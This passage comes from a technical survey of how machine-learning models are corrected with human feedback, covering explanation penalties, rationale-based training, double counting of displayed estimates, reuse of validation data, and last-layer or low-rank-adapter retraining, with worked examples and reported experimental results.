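Training can favor a function like this one. It gives the same scores as the linear model on photographs where the patch is fully present or fully absent, so it keeps all the accuracy that the patch brings on the training labels. A network that ignored the patch would lose that accuracy. The function also incurs no penalty on the photographs where the person marked the patch.

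Marking the same area in photographs without the patch would reveal the slope of 1 at $x_2 = 0$. But a slightly different network, $f = x_1 + \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - 0.25) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - 0.75)$, has zero slope in $x_2$ at both ends and still rises by 0.5 between them.

Using an altered copy catches both versions because it compares the score with and without the patch. But somebody has to work out how to change the irrelevant feature in each kind of data, and *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) gives this as a reason to prefer the penalty.

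Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, observed this bending in a trained network. They fitted a three-layer network to points on a plane, where only the horizontal coordinate was supposed to matter, and penalised the gradient on the vertical coordinate at every training point. The boundary between the two classes was almost vertical at each of those points but curved overall, and strong weight decay straightened it.

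They also proved a related result for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Even when the slope along the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, changing that feature can still change the output, by an amount that grows with the size of the change. The effect is small only if the function is very smooth. A linear model is an extreme case of smoothness, which is why a correction made at its training points also holds far from them. But smoothing a deep network also limits how it can use relevant features.

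Heo and colleagues' alternative is to change the marked features during training and require the right answer anyway. This has a weakness of its own when there are many irrelevant features. In one of their examples, $D$ irrelevant features each match the right answer perfectly in training, while the single relevant feature matches it with noise of variance $1/K$. If training adds independent random noise to the irrelevant features, the relevant one ends up with a weight of

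$$\frac{K}{K + D}.$$

With $K = 10$, that is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.10 for 90. The model can average over 90 noisy features, so the noise largely cancels out. A snowy background covers thousands of pixels, so adding noise to each pixel separately may do little to stop a network from using the background. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining altered inputs with the gradient penalty.

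### When only the explanation changes

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found that text classifiers can also satisfy a penalty on their explanations without changing which words they rely on. They trained a language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The training loss penalised any difference between the model's attribution and a *rationale*, the words people had marked as the reason for the label.

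One version applied the penalty to attention in the network's top layer, the weight that layer gives to each word. A stricter version applied it to attention combined across all layers ("rollout") and required training to keep the penalty close to its minimum. The researchers then checked both networks with other attribution methods. The scores below measure how well each method's attribution picks out the rationale, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

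| Attribution method used for the check | No penalty | Penalty on top-layer attention | Strict penalty on rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

The penalty on top-layer attention raised the score for that attention by 43 points but left most of the other scores unchanged, probably because the network adjusted its last layer while the lower layers kept using the same words. The strict penalty changed every score, but the classifier's F1 on test reviews from the same collection fell from 94.4 to 91.1, and the classifier also did worse on all four outside collections of reviews.

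The milder penalty slightly improved results on those outside collections. On one, the average F1 score rose from 91.0 to 93.1, largely because fewer of the 15 training runs went badly. There is little sign that the improvement came from greater reliance on the marked words.

Every training review had a rationale, so scarcity cannot explain these results, and more corrections of the same kind would not have helped. The results depended on which explanation the penalty applied to, and the version of the penalty that was harder to satisfy superficially also reduced accuracy more.

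### Switching shortcuts and forgetting

A network can switch to another spurious feature even when a correction works perfectly on the marked one. For example, suppose a linear model should give wolves a score of 1, and every wolf in its training set stands in snow among pine trees. The model starts with a weight of 0.2 on the muzzle, 0.8 on snow and 0 on pines. A correction then fixes the weight on snow at zero, so the wolves' score drops to 0.2.

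Further training has to make up the missing 0.8. The muzzle and the pines appear in every wolf photograph, so gradient descent raises both weights by 0.4, the muzzle's to 0.6 and the pines' to 0.4. A husky among pine trees now gets 0.4 towards "wolf" from the pines alone.

A model penalised for relying on some features tends to switch to others. Ross and colleagues use this tendency when data has no annotations, penalising the features one model relied on so that the next model finds different ones. Researchers can easily miss such a switch in a test with one planted patch, because they know of no second shortcut to check.

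Forgetting has a different cause. Fine-tuning on corrections leaves out the old examples. Consider another linear model that should score wolves at 1 and huskies at 0, and calls anything above 0.5 a wolf. In this example, wolves have a muzzle strength of 1, while huskies have a muzzle strength of 0.7 and always have blue eyes. The only correction is a copy of a wolf photograph with the snow changed to grass.

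| | Before the correction | Fine-tuned on the copy alone | Refitted with the old photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on muzzle | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weight on snow | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Weight on blue eyes | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.70 |
| Score: wolf on snow | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Score: wolf on grass (the copy) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score: husky on grass | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Score: husky on snow | 0.80 | 1.36 | 0.00 |

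The copy contains neither snow nor blue eyes, so fine-tuning on it changes only the weight on the muzzle. The model now classifies the copy correctly, but it misclassifies a husky on grass as a wolf, which it previously got right. It also relies on snow as much as before. Refitting on the copy together with one old photograph of a wolf on snow and one of a husky on grass fixes both problems, because only one set of weights gives the right score for all three photographs.

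*Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization* (Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee, 2021) reports a similar effect in a language model trained in rounds on labels from an earlier version of itself. Reusing the few human-labelled examples in every round worked better than using them only at the start, because it kept the model from drifting away from the original task.

Stopping early can also limit forgetting. If fine-tuning in the example had stopped when the weight on the muzzle reached 0.6, the model would have classified both animals on grass correctly, with scores of 0.60 and 0.28. It would still have misclassified a husky on snow as a wolf. In a real network, deciding when to stop requires examples held out from training.

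### Why scarcity also spoils tuning

Besides the stopping point, someone has to choose the step size and the strength of any penalty, usually by comparing settings on held-out data. With ten corrections, holding out two removes a fifth of the feedback from training, and two cases provide very little evidence. An update that carries over to only half of new cases has a 25% chance of passing both. If someone tries five such updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes both is $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%. The held-out corrections are also not a random sample, since people can correct only what the program shows them.

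Ordinary validation data are easier to get, but they can favour a model that uses the shortcut. Suppose snow predicts the right label in 95% of the validation photographs, and a model that relies on the animal is right in 90% of them. A model that relies entirely on snow would score 95%, so validation would select the faulty model. On photographs where snow predicts the right label only half the time, the faulty model would score 50%, while the other would still score 90%.

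Choosing the model whose explanations look most human does not reliably solve this. Ferreira and colleagues found no systematic way to tell, from the measures available during model selection, which classifiers would do best on other collections of reviews.

Published experiments often have far more data for tuning than a person giving a few corrections would have. Bhat and colleagues trained on 100 labelled examples per class and used validation data to decide when to stop training and which round's model to keep. For one dataset, they had 300 training examples and about 9,800 validation examples. Their results show what a model can learn from few examples when it has been tuned well, which is harder to do when examples for tuning are also scarce.

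### What experiments with rationales found

Many experiments on learning from human reasons use text and rationales. They give an optimistic picture of learning from scarce corrections, because most of the datasets have a rationale for every training example. Rationales also differ from corrections such as "ignore the snow" because they usually mark what a model should use rather than what it should ignore.

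Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, first tested whether human rationales contain useful information. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the language model BERT judged 68% of answers correctly from the full text and 74% from the rationale alone. But that advantage depended on having the rationale at test time. They next trained a model in two parts, one to pick out the rationale and the other to answer from it. When training simply rewarded a word-by-word match with the human rationales, this model did worse than plain BERT on two of three datasets.

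| Dataset | Plain BERT | Trained to match every word | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The best variants treated some mistakes as worse than others. Leaving out 40% of a rationale's words eliminated its advantage on MultiRC, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Carton and colleagues therefore tried penalising omissions more heavily, selecting whole sentences, and letting the part of the model that answers also see the unmarked words. The gains on MultiRC and FEVER were statistically significant, but the 0.4-point gain on E-SNLI was not.

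They conclude that matching human rationales as closely as possible is not necessarily the best way to improve accuracy. The results suggest that giving every marked word equal weight is a poor target, but not that ignoring people helps, because the best variants agreed with the human rationales better overall than the simple version did. Finding these variants meant training 72 models for each of the first two datasets and 36 for the third, which is a lot of tuning for gains of 0.4 to about 3 points.

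Explanations can also match human rationales more closely without making the model more accurate. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, trained a model on E-SNLI so that its explanations would match human rationales and reflect what the model used to make its predictions. Agreement with the rationales rose from 0.25 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy went from 90.5% to 90.3%. Accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.1% on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs on which shortcuts such as counting shared words fail, so there was no sign that the better explanations had made the model rely less on those shortcuts.

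Bhat and colleagues' experiments come closest to scarce feedback. With 100 labelled examples per class, BERT reached an average F1 score of 61 across five datasets. Adding a rationale for each example raised the score to 62. Self-training on the remaining, unlabelled examples, with several extra loss terms for the rationales, raised it to 66. BERT trained on all the labels scored 77.

The increase from 62 to 66 does not show how much the rationales contributed, because the comparison has no model that self-trained on labels alone. The self-generated rationales also got worse after about ten rounds on most of the datasets. One of the extra loss terms trains the model to give the same answer from the rationale as from the whole text. When this was the only extra term used, the model marked the entire text as the rationale, which satisfies the requirement perfectly but makes the rationale useless.

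In a broader test, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four language models on 14 versions of tasks from six datasets, with a penalty that pushed the attention in each model's last layer towards the human rationale. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task (6 of 14 for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo). By the researchers' estimate of consistency, only about 10 of those improvements held up across training runs, and five of the 10 were for BERT. That figure is rough because each combination had only three runs.

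These results confirm the earlier pattern of small, unreliable gains and extend it to newer kinds of model, with one clear exception. Rationales improved BERT's F1 score by 14% when it had to recognise arguments about topics absent from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. A correction should help most in this setting, because a shortcut such as topic-specific vocabulary stops working when the topic changes. But the other three models did not benefit in the same way, and even this task had 4,000 annotated training sentences.

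The 2025 study also suggests that researchers may struggle to identify useful rationales in advance. A common measure, sufficiency, compares a model's confidence given only the rationale with its confidence given the whole text. In the study, sufficiency did not reliably predict where rationales would improve a model. Carton and colleagues had run into the same problem when they tried skipping rationales that led the model to a wrong answer. Skipping them had no effect on one dataset and lowered accuracy on the other two.

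Results from both studies favour marking more words rather than fewer. When several people had annotated the same text for hate speech, Kamp and colleagues mostly got better results using every word that at least one annotator had marked than using only the words that all of them had marked.

### When a correction is worth more than a label

A correction can still contain a lot of information. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, while marking which of 20 words are irrelevant carries up to 20 bits, because there are $2^{20}$ possible answers. If snow and wolves always appear together in a collection, no number of further labels from it can separate them, but a single correction can mark the snow as irrelevant.

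Hase and Bansal (2021, *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*) found that explanations greatly improved accuracy on an artificial task. Each example was a list of 20 numbers, and the label depended on which of two particular numbers occurred more often. There were 500 groups of examples, each with its own numbers to count. With 5,000 labelled examples, the language model RoBERTa was right only about 62% of the time. When it could also look up explanations from earlier examples, which listed the numbers that mattered in each group, it was right over 98% of the time. With ten times as many labelled examples but no explanations, it reached only 87%.

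The advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the conditions, which makes the experiment useful for working out when a correction should help:

- **The model has to be able to tell which other cases a correction applies to.** Each list began with a number identifying its group. Without that number, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
- **The correction has to contain something the model cannot easily learn from labels.** When there were only a few groups, RoBERTa worked out what to count by itself.
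- **Training has to force the model to use the correction.** When a second pair of numbers always gave the same answer as the right pair during training, accuracy stayed at around 75%, even when the explanation named the right pair.

The last of these matters most for spurious features, which also give the right answer in training. Hase and Bansal supplied explanations as extra text to read, but the training labels did not push the model toward the right pair. A penalty on a linear model avoids this problem because it acts directly on the feature's weight. In a deep network, the penalty can fall to zero while the model still uses the spurious feature, as the relu example shows.

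Real data may not meet these conditions. Looking up explanations brought no improvement on any of the three existing language datasets that Hase and Bansal tried, although one had over 549,000 explanations. The other two had 203 and 169, closer to what a person might supply. The comparison with labels also depends on how quickly people can give them, as the EluciDebug study showed.

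## How showing people the model's explanation can count the same data twice

A correction is most useful when it contains something that the training data do not. But people who read an explanation before answering have already seen some of what the model learned from those data, and their answers may partly repeat it. In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) trace a form of overfitting to this repetition. The program shows a person something it calculated from the training data, asks for feedback, and then adds the answer to the model as if it were independent evidence. Whatever the person took from the display now counts twice. This can happen even in a simple linear model, so the problem is separate from the flexibility of deep networks.

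Suppose a model predicts star ratings from the words in product reviews, and "Tuesday" happens to occur mostly in the good reviews in a small training set. The model gives the word a 0.70 probability of being relevant, which is odds of 2.33 to 1. A person with no opinion agrees and answers 0.70. Treating the answer as new evidence multiplies the odds by 2.33, to 5.44, which is a probability of 0.84. If the program displays 0.84 in the next round and the person agrees again, the probability reaches 0.97, although the word's link to good reviews is a coincidence and the person knew nothing about it.

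### Dividing out the displayed estimate

Daee and colleagues assume that people combine their own knowledge with the displayed estimate by Bayes' theorem, and they reverse that calculation to recover what the person knew. If $m$ is the displayed probability that a word is relevant and $q$ is the person's answer, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{m}{1-m}\cdot\frac{A}{1-A}.$$

Here $A$ is the likelihood of the person's own knowledge if the word is relevant, and $1-A$ is its likelihood if the word is irrelevant, scaled so that the two add up to 1. Solving for $A$ gives

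$$A = \frac{q/m}{q/m + (1-q)/(1-m)}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the person added nothing to the model's estimate. The program then updates the model with $A$ instead of $q$.

The table applies the formula to average answers from the paper's experiment. The last two columns show the model's new probability for each word on its own, first when the program uses the raw answer as evidence and then when it uses $A$.

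| Word | Displayed ($m$) | Average answer ($q$) | Inferred $A$ | Model after raw answer | Model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| recommend | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| heavy | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

For "best", the answer adds almost nothing, since $A$ is 1.011 / (1.011 + 0.909), or about 0.53. The raw answer would still make the model nearly certain. For "recommend", people disagreed strongly with the display, and $A$ is 4.625 / (4.625 + 0.310), or about 0.94.

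The other two words show that double counting can also weaken a correction. People who saw 0.16 for "recommend" took that into account and still answered 0.74, but using the raw answer brings the model's estimate to only 0.35 because the low estimate counts twice. For "heavy", the update goes in the wrong direction. People thought the word was more relevant than the model's estimate of 0.20 implied, but the update lowers that estimate to 0.12.

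### What the experiment found

Daee and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews of kitchen products. Their linear model predicted ratings from 824 words and word pairs. They trained it on only 500 reviews and measured its error on 4,649 others. They recruited 48 university students and researchers to judge the relevance of 70 of these terms with sliders from 0 to 1. For one group, every slider started at 0. For the other, it started at the model's estimate, and participants knew this. The program recorded an answer only if the participant moved the slider, so leaving it alone did not count as agreement. Daee and colleagues excluded three people who had skipped most of the questions or finished in under three minutes.

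| Group | Error without feedback | Error with raw answers | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders started at 0 (23 people) | 1.835 | 1.749 | – |
| Sliders started at the model's estimate (22 people) | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

The correction lowered the squared error for all 22 people who saw the estimates and made the average gain from their feedback about 40% larger. It helped more, on average, for the 12 who said they had considered the estimates than for the ten who said they mostly had not. The typical error fell from 1.35 stars without feedback to 1.31 with corrected feedback. Uncorrected answers were also better than no feedback, so double counting reduced the benefit of asking people but did not eliminate it.

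It is less clear why the correction worked. Raw answers had almost the same error whether or not people had seen the estimates, so the display did no visible harm overall. The information it gave people may have roughly offset the harm from double counting. A useful control would have been to apply the same division to the answers of the group that saw no estimates. If that had also lowered their error, the correction's benefit could not have come from removing the display's influence.

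The correction may also remove too much. Among people who saw the model's estimates, the average correlation between their answers and the estimates was 0.46 before the correction and −0.017 after it. Daee and colleagues take this as a sign of success, but the correlation was 0.33 even among people who had seen no estimates, presumably because people and the model were often both right. A correction that brings the correlation close to zero has therefore probably discarded some real knowledge.

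The study covered a single round of feedback, so it did not test whether the error builds up over several rounds as it does in the "Tuesday" example. The correction takes very little computation, since the program only has to store what it displayed and do a short calculation for each answer. However, the display and the answer must be probabilities of the same thing. A heat map and a mask over the snow are not, so the formula does not carry over directly to image classifiers.

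### People may average instead

The group whose sliders started at 0 allows a rough check of the assumption about Bayes' theorem. On average, they put the relevance of "recommend" at 0.84. Combining that with the displayed estimate of 0.16 using Bayes' theorem gives 0.50, but people who saw the estimate answered 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.21 for "heavy", where people answered 0.36, and 0.97 for "best", where they answered 0.90. For all three words, the display seems to have moved people less than Bayes' theorem implies. If so, dividing out the displayed estimate in full overcorrects. This is only suggestive, because the groups consisted of different people, the paper lists only the ten words on which they differed most, and starting a slider at 0 may pull answers down.

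That pull is an example of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first value one sees. Daee and colleagues acknowledge that feedback given with their sliders is prone to it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI system's estimates. Their second estimates were close to an average of their first estimates and the AI's, with slightly more weight on their own. They gave the AI's estimates more weight under time pressure. In about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinically important threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

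Averaging makes sense for two measurements of the same quantity, but it understates the combined strength of two independent pieces of evidence. If a person's own knowledge points to 0.80 and the display also shows 0.80, Bayes' theorem gives 0.94, but someone who averages them will answer 0.80. The formula then returns $A = 0.5$, which discards everything that person knew.

If people give their feedback before they see the model's explanation, there is no need to guess how they combine the explanation with their own knowledge. In *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016) had ten people mark all 824 words and phrases in advance as relevant, not relevant or uncertain, and the program then used those answers as needed. This works for general knowledge about words, but not for correcting an explanation,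 because people have to see the explanation before they can say what is wrong with it.

### Does the order of errors matter?

People might also judge an explanation differently depending on whether the previous ones were right. Pesenti and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with the face-box task described earlier. In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 boxes in one session. The classifier placed 60% of the boxes correctly for everyone. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, stayed at 60% for another, and fell from 80% to 40% for a third group.

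In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images and were told that the classifier had been updated in between. The classifier placed 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes correctly in the first session, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone, with 60% of the boxes placed correctly.

| Measure | Classifier improved | Stayed the same | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
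| Experiment 1: face area covered by participants' boxes | 76% | 75% | 76% |
| Experiment 1: overlap with misplaced boxes, hard images | 19% | 24% | 24% |
| Experiment 1: trust, from 1 to 7 | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| Experiment 2, second session: face area covered | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Experiment 2, second session: face area covered when the box was misplaced | 68% | 69% | 70% |
| Experiment 2, second session: overlap with all the classifier's boxes | 63% | 62% | 61% |
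| Experiment 2, second session: trust, from 1 to 7 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

The clearest order effect is the five-point difference in the second row. On hard images, people who saw most of the errors early followed misplaced boxes less closely, which is helpful caution. The differences in the fifth row are statistically significant but only one or two points, and Pesenti and colleagues suggest they may be noise.

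A larger experiment on a different task also found little effect of order. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven.

These results are good evidence that the order of errors matters little. They provide little evidence about double counting, because the fictitious classifier never learned from anyone's feedback. Every participant also saw a box, so the results don't show where people would have placed one unprompted. Participants' lower accuracy on misplaced boxes, mentioned earlier, was a much larger effect than that of order. Anchoring could explain part of it, but confirming a good box is also easier than moving a bad one.

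Other human factors made more difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment. People rejected fewer figures if they had to type in the right one each time, and explanatory interactive learning always requires similar extra work. Participants with a favourable view of AI let more errors through. Overall, participants corrected 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of those that broke the task's reporting rules.

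Giving feedback can also change what people think of a model. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants who gave feedback thought the system was less accurate than participants who gave none did, regardless of how its accuracy had changed.

### When validation data become training data

Testing on held-out data would normally reveal that a model had learned a coincidence. But Daee and colleagues point out that if users see the validation results and adjust their corrections in response, the validation set effectively becomes another training set. A user might keep every correction that raises the validation score and undo the rest. Some of the kept corrections raise the score only because of chance features of the validation examples, so keeping them fits the model to those features even though the model is never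 trained on the examples.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new cases. A simulated analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least 0.01 in size, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It classified over 63% of the held-out examples correctly.

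Chance alone accounts for that score. Random correlations in samples of this size have a standard deviation of 0.01, so about 5% of the features, or 500, pass the check in both sets. Those features have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the held-out labels. Their combined signal for the right label is 500 × 0.015 = 7.5, against random variation of √500, or about 22. A signal of 7.5/22, or 0.34 standard deviations, gives the right answer about 63% of the time.

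Dwork and colleagues also put a limit on the damage such reactions can do. If a misleading validation result has probability at most $\beta$ for a model chosen in advance, the probability is at most $2^k\beta$ after the user has reacted to $k$ yes-or-no results. With 200 validation photographs, the chance that the score of a model chosen in advance is off by ten points or more is at most 3.7%. After five reactions the limit is above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. With 2,000 photographs, the limit is still below 1% after 50 reactions. This is a worst case, and an ordinary user would probably do less harm, but small validation sets clearly become unreliable quickly when they are reused.

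Their remedy, Thresholdout, reveals less about the held-out data. When the training and held-out scores are close, it returns only the training score. When they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. This prevented the false 63% score in the experiment, but the experiment used 10,000 held-out examples, far more than most people correcting a model will have. With a small collection, it is simpler to set some examples aside and use them once, after the last correction.

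Those examples also need labels from people who have not seen the model's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme, some unaided and some with a language model's suggestions. For one set of conversations, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both cases. The themes were open to interpretation, so some suggestions may have improved the labels, but the higher score cannot show that because the model influenced the labels used to grade it.

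## Retraining only a small part of the model

Setting examples aside for a final test can reveal overfitting but does not prevent it. Training fewer of the weights and keeping the rest *frozen*, meaning fixed at their old values, can limit it. An update then has fewer ways to fit ten corrected photographs without fixing the fault, and it usually takes less computation. However, any fault in the frozen weights remains.

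### How much is left to train

The standard version of BERT, the language model used in several of the experiments with rationales, has about 110 million parameters. It uses nearly all of them to turn a text into 768 numbers, called features, and the last layer turns those features into a score for each class. Training can also change a *low-rank adapter*, a small addition to a frozen weight matrix.

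| What training can change | Parameters | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | about 110,000,000 | 100% |
| Rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each of the 12 layers | 294,912 | 0.27% |
| Last layer, for two classes | 1,538 | 0.0014% |

Even 1,538 parameters are a lot for ten corrections. Unless the feature vectors of the ten texts are linearly dependent, the last layer can be set to give those texts any combination of scores. Such a setting may fit the ten texts without generalising to others. Freezing most of the network reduces the room for overfitting but doesn't eliminate it, so the old examples are still useful as an anchor.

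Those old examples take much less computation if everything before the last layer is frozen. The program runs each example through the frozen part once and stores the resulting features, which take up about 400 megabytes for 50,000 photographs and an image network with 2,048 features. In the earlier example with that many photographs and 20 rounds of corrections, refitting the whole network took 10.2 million passes. Retraining only the last layer takes 52,000 passes, one for each photograph and altered copy, plus a small logistic regression in each round. A person can then update the model quickly and keep the protection of the old data, provided the fault is in the last layer.

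### Staying close to the old weights

A distance penalty is a softer restriction, which lets every weight change but discourages large changes. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information*, used such a penalty to correct a network that writes captions for videos. They had trained the network so that individual neurons responded to topics such as dogs, dancing or swimming. When a caption leaves out something important, the user names the missing topic, and the program corrects the network in two steps.

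First, it finds the neurons for that topic and raises their activations by the average amount they show in training videos about it. This turns the video's features $\mathbf{v}$ into a target $\mathbf{v}^*$. Second, it fine-tunes the part of the network that produces the features, so that the network reaches the target by itself. The loss is

$$\|\mathbf{v}' - \mathbf{v}^*\|^2 + \mu\,\|\theta' - \theta\|^2,$$

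where $\mathbf{v}'$ are the new features, $\theta$ the old weights and $\theta'$ the new ones. A large $\mu$ keeps the weights almost where they were, while a $\mu$ of zero gives ordinary fine-tuning on one video.

Dong and colleagues picked 20 test videos with inaccurate captions, corrected the network on the first half of each and looked at its captions for the second half. They judged 17 of the 20 more accurate. Average caption quality on the whole test set rose slightly, from 0.446 to 0.449 on one standard score and from 0.297 to 0.298 on another. The test-set scores are good evidence against severe forgetting, but the 17 improved captions are weak evidence that the corrections carry over to other videos, because the second half of a video usually looks a lot like the first. The paper also gives no results for $\mu = 0$, so it's unclear how much the penalty contributed.

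The earlier example of forgetting shows what a distance penalty can and cannot do. The only correction there, a wolf on grass, could change nothing but the weight on the muzzle, which started at 0.20. Fine-tuning with a penalty minimises

$$(1 - w)^2 + \mu\,(w - 0.20)^2,$$

where $w$ is the weight on the muzzle. With $\mu = 1$ the minimum is at 0.60, exactly where early stopping left it, so the result is the same: the model gets both animals on grass right but still mistakes a husky on snow for a wolf. The penalty limits side effects without giving training any information about the fault.

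A distance penalty doesn't need the old data, only a copy of the old weights. However, distance between weights is only a rough guide to changes in the model's behaviour. A small change to a weight that thousands of predictions depend on can do more damage than a large change to one that rarely matters.

### Retraining the last layer

Retraining only the last layer works if the network already computes the right features but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this is often true. They used Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of land birds and water birds with backgrounds of land or water. In the standard version, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs. The two groups with matching backgrounds contain 3,498 and 1,057 photographs,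 while the other two contain only 184 and 56.

The researchers trained a network on several versions of the data and tested it on ordinary photographs and on images of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, the network's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

| Training photographs | Ordinary test photographs | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
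| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, and it did very badly when the backgrounds changed. Yet with no background in the image, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds. It had learned what the birds look like, but its predictions depended more on the background.

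Kirichenko and colleagues call their remedy deep feature reweighting. They train the network as usual, freeze everything before the last layer, and then fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set in which all four groups are the same size. In that set the background no longer helps to predict the bird, so giving it weight does not improve the fit. The method matched or beat methods that need more computation on standard benchmarks, and on large networks trained on ImageNet it took only minutes on a single graphics processor. Retraining on held-out photographs worked much better than reusing the training photographs, presumably because the network had already fitted the training photographs closely.

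Using a balanced set matters more than the choice of layer. Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer could help even on an unbalanced sample of the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes the improvement to group balance. When the held-out set had the same balance as the training set, retraining the last layer was no better than ordinary training, but when its balance was better, worst-group accuracy rose sharply. The experiments did not support the initial hypothesis that the held-out photographs helped because the network had not yet squeezed their features together by class.

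Retraining only the last layer still requires examples that contradict the shortcut. Someone has to identify them, and collections with a strong shortcut contain few. The smallest of the four groups in the Waterbirds training set has 56 photographs, so a balanced subset could have at most 4 × 56 = 224. Human corrections could help supply the missing examples. If a person marks the snow behind a wolf as irrelevant, it becomes possible to generate equal numbers of wolves on grass and huskies on snow.

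Another way to get closer to balance is to use the network's own mistakes. One method that Hill and colleagues examined weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma \hat{p}}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the network assigns to the right class. With $\gamma = 4$, a husky on snow with $\hat{p} = 0.10$ counts 30 times as much as a wolf on snow with $\hat{p} = 0.95$. The method needs no group labels, but it also gives extra weight to photographs that the network gets wrong for other reasons, such as a mistaken label.

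### When the fault lies deeper

The last layer can only reweight the features it receives. If the network has merged the muzzle and the snow into a single feature, $z = 0.2\,\text{muzzle} + 0.8\,\text{snow}$, any nonzero weight on $z$ applies to the snow as well as the muzzle.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a limit of this kind using pictures whose top half showed an easy digit and whose bottom half showed what the network should have used. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network ignored the bottom half and got every picture wrong in the group where it did worst. A new last layer still recovered high accuracy if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It did much less well if the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which are harder to tell apart. Once 1% of the training pictures broke the pattern, a new last layer could recover the cars and trucks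 too.

The useful information may also be missing from the last layer but present in an earlier one. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore trained the new classifier on features selected from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. The network stays frozen, so the program can still store the features, but having more features to choose from creates more ways to overfit.

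Low-rank adapters can change what the earlier layers calculate. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ with 768 rows and 768 columns. Training freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has 768 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 768 columns. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank. With $r = 8$, the adapter has 12,288 parameters, compared with 589,824 in $W$. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero, so that the network behaves exactly as before until the first step.

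A rank of 1 is enough for some corrections. If snow corresponds to a single direction $s$ of length 1 in the layer's input, an adapter can set $A = s^{\top}$ and $B = -Ws$, which gives

$$W'x = W\bigl(x - (s \cdot x)\,s\bigr).$$

The layer then removes the snow from every input, including photographs that nobody has corrected. If snow occupies 20 independent directions, for texture, brightness and so on, a rank-8 adapter on this matrix cannot remove them all.

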